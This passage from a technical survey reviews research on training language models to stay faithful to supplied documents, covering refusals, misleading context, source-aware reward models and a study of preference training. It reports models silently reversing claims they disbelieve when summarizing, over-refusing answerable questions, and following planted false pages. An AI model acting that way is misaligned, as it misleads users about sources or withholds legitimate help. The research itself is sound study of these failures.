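Three of the four results are clear improvements. In the fourth, the model went from refusing too often to answering too often, and ordinary SFT on the same data did slightly better, at 69.0%. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once. Their method also needs questions with marked evidence, which are expensive to make.

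They also tested published Trust-Align models. The 8-billion-parameter one refused 98% of the unanswerable QASPER questions but answered only 10% of the answerable ones correctly. The test prompts differed from its training prompts, which may exaggerate the problem, but its refusal behavior clearly didn't adjust well to new material. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with ARENA, a reinforcement learning method with no reward for refusing, had the opposite problem and answered almost every unanswerable question.

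How answerable and unanswerable prompts are combined in training also matters. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) compared two training sets. One used each question twice, once with sufficient documents and once with insufficient ones. The other took its answerable and unanswerable questions from different datasets, and models trained on it tended to use the style of the dataset, instead of the documents, to decide whether to answer. For example, if every unanswerable training question is about museums and every answerable one is about football, the model may learn to refuse questions about museums. Pairing each question with both kinds of documents gave the best results in most cases.

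### Training a model when to trust the context

Refusal doesn't help when the prompt contains a false answer. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this problem, called MIST, and reported results for many models released in 2026. It has 1,000 questions, mostly about mathematics, science and everyday reasoning. Each appears in four versions: alone, with text that points to a wrong answer, with text that points to the right one, and with irrelevant text. The added text might be a search result, a forum reply or a note from an answer key. The main measure is the flip rate, the share of questions the model gets right when the question appears alone but wrong when the misleading text is added.

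| Model | Accuracy, no added text | Accuracy, misleading text | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 86.1% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 84.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 84.5% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 73.1% | 24.6% |
| Seed 1.8 | 93.3% | 56.7% | 39.7% |

Even the best of these models abandons about one in ten of its correct answers. Sun and colleagues wrote the texts to mislead, so the rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. The rates also aren't comparable with ClashEval's, because a model can solve a mathematics problem again but can't work out when a museum opened.

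Their training method, SCOPE, looks for questions that a model answers correctly alone and wrongly with the misleading text. The correct response becomes the chosen answer, normally in the model's own words, and the misled response becomes the rejected one. This is Context-DPO turned around, since that method rejects the answer from memory and chooses the one that follows the false passage. SCOPE then uses the same pair with all four versions of the prompt, in equal shares, and trains with ordinary DPO. The table compares it with a warning in the prompt and with DPO on the misleading versions only:

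| Model and method | No added text | Misleading text | Correct text | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 35.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 18.3% |
| DPO, misleading only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 19.1% |
| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% | 31.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% | 21.6% |
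| DPO, misleading only | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% | 23.3% |
| SCOPE | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% | 20.6% |

When every training example contained misleading text, Llama learned to rely less on all added text, and its accuracy with correct text fell by 22 points. Training on the balanced pairs avoided this problem. But a simple warning achieved most of the reduction in flips, so SCOPE's main advantage over the warning is that it doesn't lower the other scores.

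Nearly all of SCOPE's training questions are ones the model could already answer alone, so ignoring the added text is never wrong in training. The pairs therefore don't teach the model to accept a document that corrects a false memory, which is the main reason for supplying documents. The trained models did keep most of the benefit of correct text on the benchmark. Correct text raised Llama's score by 9 points before training and 8 after. It is less clear whether this would hold for obscure facts, where the model has only a weak memory to set against the document.

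### Whether training on false documents makes models easier to mislead

Context-DPO and CANOE train on deliberately false documents and always favour the document's answer over the one from memory. The model has no sign that a document is false, and no example rewards doubting it. The simplest lesson is to follow the document whenever it conflicts with memory, and a model that has learned this will also follow a misprint, a hoax or a page planted for it to find.

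*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes the purpose of such training as shifting models from memory to context, and adds ConFiQA's altered facts to its own training data to produce that shift. CANOE's gain on FaithEval's false documents is direct evidence that such training works, but it also means that Llama 3 8B now repeats false science in about three-quarters of cases, up from about half. Rentschler and Roberts saw a similar effect after training on ordinary reading-comprehension questions, so the training documents don't have to be false.

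This doesn't yet prove that these models are more easily misled by false documents in use. FaithEval's standard prompt instructs the model to use only the document, and a user who wants a summary would want it to obey. A model might learn to follow false documents when instructed to, without relying on them when a user asks what is true, but nothing in the training encourages that distinction. One could test for it by running ClashEval on the same model before and after training, with a prompt that asks for the true answer.

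The best evidence on planted text comes from a different task. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), a user passes on a message and asks the model to act on it, for example by making a payment or filling in a form. The training set has 249 messages containing misinformation, which the model should decline to act on, and genuine counterparts, which it should act on. After training on only the genuine requests, the model was more willing to act than before. Counterfactual question sets also lack examples in which the model should reject the text.

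Conversely, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that methods for making models more factual can make them less faithful to the context. A developer who needs both could train on both kinds of example, with prompts that make clear whether the user wants to know what the document contains or what is true. If a leaflet gives the wrong date, for example, the chosen answer would give "1931" when the prompt asks for a summary, and "The leaflet gives 1931, but I believe it was 1934" when a visitor asks for the date.

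## How training for faithfulness differs from training for human preference

Nearly every chat model goes through preference training, so a developer who wants a model to follow documents has to fit one kind of training around the other. The algorithms are no obstacle, since DPO accepts pairs from any judge and GRPO accepts any number as a reward. The difficulty is that the two kinds of judge want different things:

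| | Preference training | Training for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | People, or a reward model that predicts their choices | A checker |
| What the judge sees | The prompt and two complete answers, often with no document | A claim or an answer, and the source |
| What counts as an error | Anything that makes the rater like the answer less | A claim that the source contradicts or, under stricter rules, doesn't support |
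| What earns nothing | Agreement with the source, unless the rater looks it up | Relevance, completeness, clarity and tone |

A human rater can check two answers against a document included in the prompt, but reading a document of 2,500 tokens, the average in FACTS Grounding, takes about eight minutes. Deciding which of two short answers sounds better takes a few seconds. The ratings described earlier suggest that people don't give much weight to whether the source supports an answer. Raters gave the lowest usefulness score to the search engine with the most precise citations, and showed no clear preference for the answers that Authored-Sentence Credit had made more faithful.

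### Why the judge needs the source

A judge who can't see the museum's leaflet can't reward agreement with it, however much the judge knows about museums. Let p be the chance that such a judge prefers "1931" to "1934" as the opening year. Now take two visitors who ask for the year, one holding a leaflet that gives 1931 and the other a leaflet that gives 1934. The judge picks the faithful answer with probability p in the first case and 1 − p in the second, so the average is

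(p + 1 − p) ÷ 2 = ½

for any value of p. Knowing the true year changes p but not the average.

Real leaflets are mostly right, so a well-informed judge who can't see the leaflet will still favour the faithful answer more than half the time. But this rewards factuality, as closed-book training does, and it fails when the leaflet differs from what the judge believes. Refusals are even harder to judge, because without the leaflet nobody can tell whether "The leaflet doesn't give the year" is true or just a way to avoid answering.

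*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc et al., 2025) trained four reward models with and without the source documents. It tested them on ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries in which one is better given the accompanying documents. The models trained with documents picked the better one 70% to 75% of the time, and those trained without them 52% to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. The models trained without documents did no better than general reward models. Their training pairs were also chosen without using factual support, so some of the drop may come from the different pairs.

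### General reward models on document-based answers

Those general reward models did have the documents in front of them during the test. The table shows three of them and two of Coman and colleagues' own models. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the model gave the better text a higher score:

| Reward model | Training pairs | Answerable: answer beats refusal | Unanswerable: refusal beats answer | Faithful answers | Complete summaries | Overall |
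|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM-2 20B | 2,400,000 | 84.4% | 31.2% | 75.2% | 70.5% | 57.0% |
| Skywork 8B | 80,000 | 92.8% | 8.0% | 72.8% | 72.9% | 59.4% |
| Skywork 27B | 80,000 | 88.8% | 23.2% | 76.8% | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| RAGferee 7B | 4,000 | 92.8% | 66.4% | 85.2% | 64.1% | 70.0% |
| RAGferee 24B | 4,000 | 92.4% | 81.6% | 87.2% | 65.3% | 75.2% |

Skywork 8B preferred an attempted answer to a refusal 92.8% of the time when the documents contained the answer, and 92.0% of the time when they didn't. Its accuracy across the two cases averages 50.4%, nearly what the argument above predicts for a judge without access to the documents. Using it as a training reward would teach a model to attempt an answer even when the documents don't contain one.

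General reward models did better at comparing a faithful answer with an unfaithful one, scoring 71% to 77%, perhaps because unfaithful answers are often implausible too. They were also slightly better than the specialised models at recognising complete summaries.

A strong general model can also act as a judge by reading both answers and naming the better one. OpenAI's o1 scored 55.3% under a stricter rule that required it to pick the better answer in both orders, where guessing would score 25%. When a refusal was justified, o1 chose it only 48.4% of the time. These results are from 2025, and current models are probably better.

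### How to build a reward model that reads the document

Coman and colleagues made their 4,000 training pairs from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries with passages that people had marked as useful or not. They built the pairs in four steps:

1. They replaced the short passages with the full web pages, where they could find them. If a page with a useful passage was missing, they relabelled the question as unanswerable. The remaining pages are still on the right subject, which makes these questions harder than ones with random documents.
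2. DeepSeek-V3 sorted the questions by topic, difficulty and other features, and software drew a balanced sample of 50,000.
3. Several open models answered each question from the documents, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled the answers for relevance, factual support and appropriate refusal.
4. For an answerable question, the chosen answer is relevant and supported, and the rejected one is irrelevant or unsupported. For an unanswerable question, the chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected one is an attempt.

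The software also balanced how often each model's answers were chosen and rejected, so that a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising one model's style. Only a tenth of the pairs involved unanswerable questions, but that was enough to produce most of the improvement on refusals. After training on 1,000 pairs, the new models already beat every earlier model on the benchmark.

The result reversed on another benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, where the general reward models scored 67% to 74% and the RAGferee models 59% to 63%. Removing the documents lowered the general models' scores by only 3 to 5 points and raised the RAGferee models' scores by 3 to 8. Coman and colleagues conclude that the benchmark mostly measures general preferences. The small drop in the general models' scores supports this conclusion, but RAG-RewardBench also tests citations and conflicting documents, which the RAGferee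 pairs don't specifically cover. DeepSeek-V3 supplied all the labels, and Coman and colleagues didn't compare them with human judgements or use the reward models to train a policy model.

Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, did something similar for law, where a confident answer without legal authority behind it can do harm. They started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question they made six sets of ten passages and included the supporting passage in only three of the sets. They picked the other passages at random, by keyword search or by searching for similar meaning. Four models answered every version, and a fifth model labelled the 2,400 answers.

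An ordered rule then decided which of two answers was better. If the passages contain the answer, the rule compares four things in turn and stops at the first difference:

1. whether the response attempts an answer
2. whether the passages support it
3. whether it is correct
4. whether it is complete

If the passages don't contain the answer, only the first comparison counts and the refusal wins. Under this rule, a more complete answer always loses if its support is weaker. A fully supported answer with the wrong legal conclusion also beats a correct one with weaker support, a ranking that a lawyer might not accept. Most comparisons were ties, which left 1,220 pairs.

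Franzone and colleagues trained Ministral-8B with DPO, using the probability it gave to each answer as the reward. On their legal benchmark, training with the legal pairs alone raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%, while training on general pairs from ContextualJudgeBench raised it to 67.6%. The problem was that length gave a confusing signal, since a justified refusal is usually shorter than the unsupported answer it should be preferred to, while a complete answer is usually longer than an incomplete one. After the researchers rewrote refusals and rejected answers to match the length and structure of good ones, accuracy reached 81.8%, or 84.9% with the general pairs added.

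The trained model also did better on yes-or-no questions about American housing law, scoring 70.4%, while the untrained model scored 54.2% and chose "Yes" almost every time. The trained model gained 4 points on American bar exam questions, but that gain is too small to be sure of, and two larger Qwen models gained less than 3 points on either test. Legal experts haven't checked the labels, and Franzone and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models write better answers themselves.

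A different benchmark also named *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks. Annotators confirmed every preference. The pairs test general legal quality, including drafting and recall of statutes, so they give only indirect evidence about faithfulness. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best judge, scoring 86.9%, while the best fine-tuned reward model scored 78.3%.

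Showing the judge a reference answer raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 80.5% to 88.7% and Qwen3-14B's from 77.8% to 86.1%. A small model given a reference answer was therefore about as accurate as the best model without one. The reference didn't reliably help with drafting tasks, which have no single right text, and GPT-4o's accuracy on them fell from 68.6% to 65.3%.

### What preference training did to truthfulness in 2024

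Researchers had evidence that general preference data can make models less truthful before they tested its effect on faithfulness to documents. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful or less harmful reply. Each model went through SFT on the chosen replies and then either DPO or PPO. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average, mostly during SFT.

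The same training made the models better at recognising immoral actions, which was close to what the raters had in mind. It also raised the rate at which they agreed with stereotypes from under 40% to over 80%. Li and colleagues suggest that the training rewarded agreement with the user. TruthfulQA supplies no document, so the study measured factuality rather than faithfulness. Models of that size and age are also a poor guide to current ones.

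### Summaries of documents the model disagrees with

The closest test of preference training's effect on faithfulness is *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, from October 2026. Its dataset, FaithConflict, has 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template and present a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one claim agrees with what models believe and the other conflicts with it. In one pair, the first document concludes that infants should sleep on their backs, which is standard medical advice, and the second concludes that they should sleep on their stomachs, which is dangerous. The researchers asked 22 models and training checkpoints to summarize each document in one sentence.

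A judge model then sorted the summaries into eight kinds. Two count as faithful: those that report the claim unchanged, and those that do so and add a clearly separate disclaimer. The main measure is

FaithGap = faithful share for agreeing documents − faithful share for conflicting documents

A model has a FaithGap of zero if it reports every claim or if it distorts both kinds of claim equally often. The judge seems reliable because, on a sample of 100 summaries, it always agreed with the majority of five human annotators about whether a summary was faithful.

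Every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Two open model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, have public checkpoints from each stage of training, so the researchers could see when the gap appeared:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
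| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

After DPO, the rate at which Tulu-3 70B faithfully reported conflicting claims fell from 92.9% to 65.5%. Its rate for agreeing claims stayed at about 97%, so it hadn't become worse at summarizing. Larger models generally had larger gaps than smaller ones from the same family. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion.

The most worrying drop in faithfulness was on the conflicting documents in 386 pairs about what the researchers call safety topics. The share of Tulu-3 70B's summaries that were faithful fell from 90.9% after SFT to 36.3% after DPO, while silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%. A silent reversal of the infant document would report that the study recommends sleeping on the back, without indicating that the document states the opposite. Visible hedging, such as "claims" in place of "confirmed", rose only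 from 2.3% to 4.9%.

In 282 of the 386 pairs, the claim is about a social group, and only 52 pairs contain health misinformation. The gap was close to zero on contested political, historical and scientific questions, where models have no strong prior.

### Open disclaimers and silent changes

If a model summarizes the infant document accurately and adds "[This contradicts medical guidance.]", a parent gets a warning and a fact-checker still learns what the document recommends. Silently reversing the recommendation misleads the fact-checker and leaves the parent unaware that the document is dangerous. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* treats its finding as a failure only when a user asks the model to report a source, not when the user asks whether to follow the advice.

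FaithGap counts silent reversals, refusals and open corrections together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, 32.3 points, about the same as Tulu-3 70B's after DPO. But on the safety topics it refused to summarize 46.6% of the conflicting documents and silently reversed only 1.3%. A refusal is inconvenient, but the reader knows that something is missing. Gemma 3 27B added a separate disclaimer in 24.4% of cases, which the measure counts as faithful.

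Silent reversal also depends heavily on how the document is written. The researchers gave seven models 328 real health-misinformation posts from Reddit. With the ordinary prompt, 37% to 46% of the summaries were unfaithful, mostly because they softened the claim. Only 2 of 4,592 responses, counting those with and without written reasoning, silently reversed the claim. The 46.9% figure comes from artificial documents that state false claims with great authority, though a forged study or planted web page might look much the same.

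### Why the gap appears

The researchers propose that DPO pairs mark faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answer, and that models generalize from this to other claims they disbelieve. Raters could easily make that choice, since most people would prefer a summary that doesn't recommend a dangerous sleeping position to one that does, unless they were checking both against the document. The paper's tests support only part of this hypothesis.

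In one test, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with Tulu-3's data, once in full and once after a classifier had removed examples of safety behaviour:

| FaithGap | Full data | Without safety data |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9.7 | 8.7 |
| After DPO | 21.8 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data improved faithfulness on safety topics by 7.5 points after DPO, so the safety data contributes to the gap. But removing it slightly worsened faithfulness on mathematics and plain facts, and most of the overall gap remained. With the full data, SFT alone accounted for 44% of the final gap, so DPO isn't the only cause. Removing the safety data would also be a bad remedy because it lowered the model's safety score from 80.1 to 48.4.

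Another test used the reward model released with Tulu-3 to score pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses built from templates. The faithful response scored higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics, where the gap is widest. When real model outputs replaced the templates, the unfaithful responses scored slightly higher on safety topics, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers think those responses scored well because they were fluent and well organized, qualities that a general reward model would be expected to reward.

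They also used a fixed set of summaries to track how strongly OLMo-3 7B preferred faithful summaries to unfaithful ones at each stage of training. At every stage it preferred the faithful ones more often than not. On safety topics, the preference dropped at DPO and ended below that of the base model, which had no SFT or preference training. On other topics, it ended above the base model's. Post-training as a whole can therefore make a model favour faithful summaries more, except on subjects where raters have the strongest reason to dislike what the source contains.

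In the most useful experiment, the researchers reran Tulu-3 8B's DPO stage with faithful summaries of conflicting documents as the chosen answers, and the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This shows that DPO can preserve much more faithfulness when the training pairs favor it, though it doesn't prove that the original pairs favored unfaithful answers. The SFT model's gap was 6.3 points, so the gap still widened somewhat with the new pairs.

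### Combining the two aims

The most direct way to train for both faithfulness and human preference is to add a helpfulness term to a reward for supported claims, like the bonus of μ that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues gave for beating a reference answer. With μ at 0.1, an answer with 40 supported claims out of 50 that wins the comparison scores 0.884, while one with 45 that loses it scores 0.882, so the bonus offsets about five unsupported claims. If the bonus is too small, the model still gains by padding its answers, but if it is too large, the reward approaches a general quality rating, which by itself raised long-form errors from 61.9% to 65.4% in the experiments by Chen, Asai and colleagues.

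With a gate like the one in *MedAgent-R1*, or an ordered rule like Franzone and colleagues', good style or added detail can't make up for an unsupported claim. But a gate also magnifies the checker's mistakes. If a checker passes 90% of supported claims and its errors are independent, an explanation with ten supported claims passes only 35% of the time. Training then favors explanations with fewer claims. The gate in *MedAgent-R1* also left the medical model more dependent on finding relevant documents.

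Developers can also train for the two aims in separate stages, which lets them use existing data and tune each stage separately. But a later stage can undo an earlier one. Tulu-3 70B summarized faithfully after SFT but much less faithfully after DPO. The final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that software can check, did not improve its faithfulness. A developer who trains for faithfulness first would have to measure it again after every later stage, using documents that contradict the answers the model gives without them, because ordinary documents wouldn't reveal the change.

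Putting faithfulness pairs and human-preference pairs into one DPO run avoids the problem of training order, and Lin and colleagues' FLAME did this without making answers less helpful. But pairs that disagree about the same kind of answer counteract each other. If a share q of the pairs prefers the faithful summary, the DPO loss is lowest when σ(m) = q, where m is the margin in favor of that summary. The best margin is about 2.2 when nine in ten pairs favor the faithful summary, but zero when the pairs are evenly split, which leaves the relative probabilities of the two summaries unchanged by training. Raters therefore need to see the source, or their choices will work against the faithfulness pairs.

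An instruction in the prompt takes the least work, but its effect is less predictable. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* tested an instruction to report only what the document states and add no judgement. On conflicting documents, GPT-4o's share of faithful responses rose from 78.6% to 96.1%, but Gemma 3 12B's fell from 86.7% to 80.1%. Before the instruction, Gemma had often reported a claim about a social group accurately and added a separate disclaimer. The instruction ruled out disclaimers, and Gemma then reported fewer of those claims faithfully.
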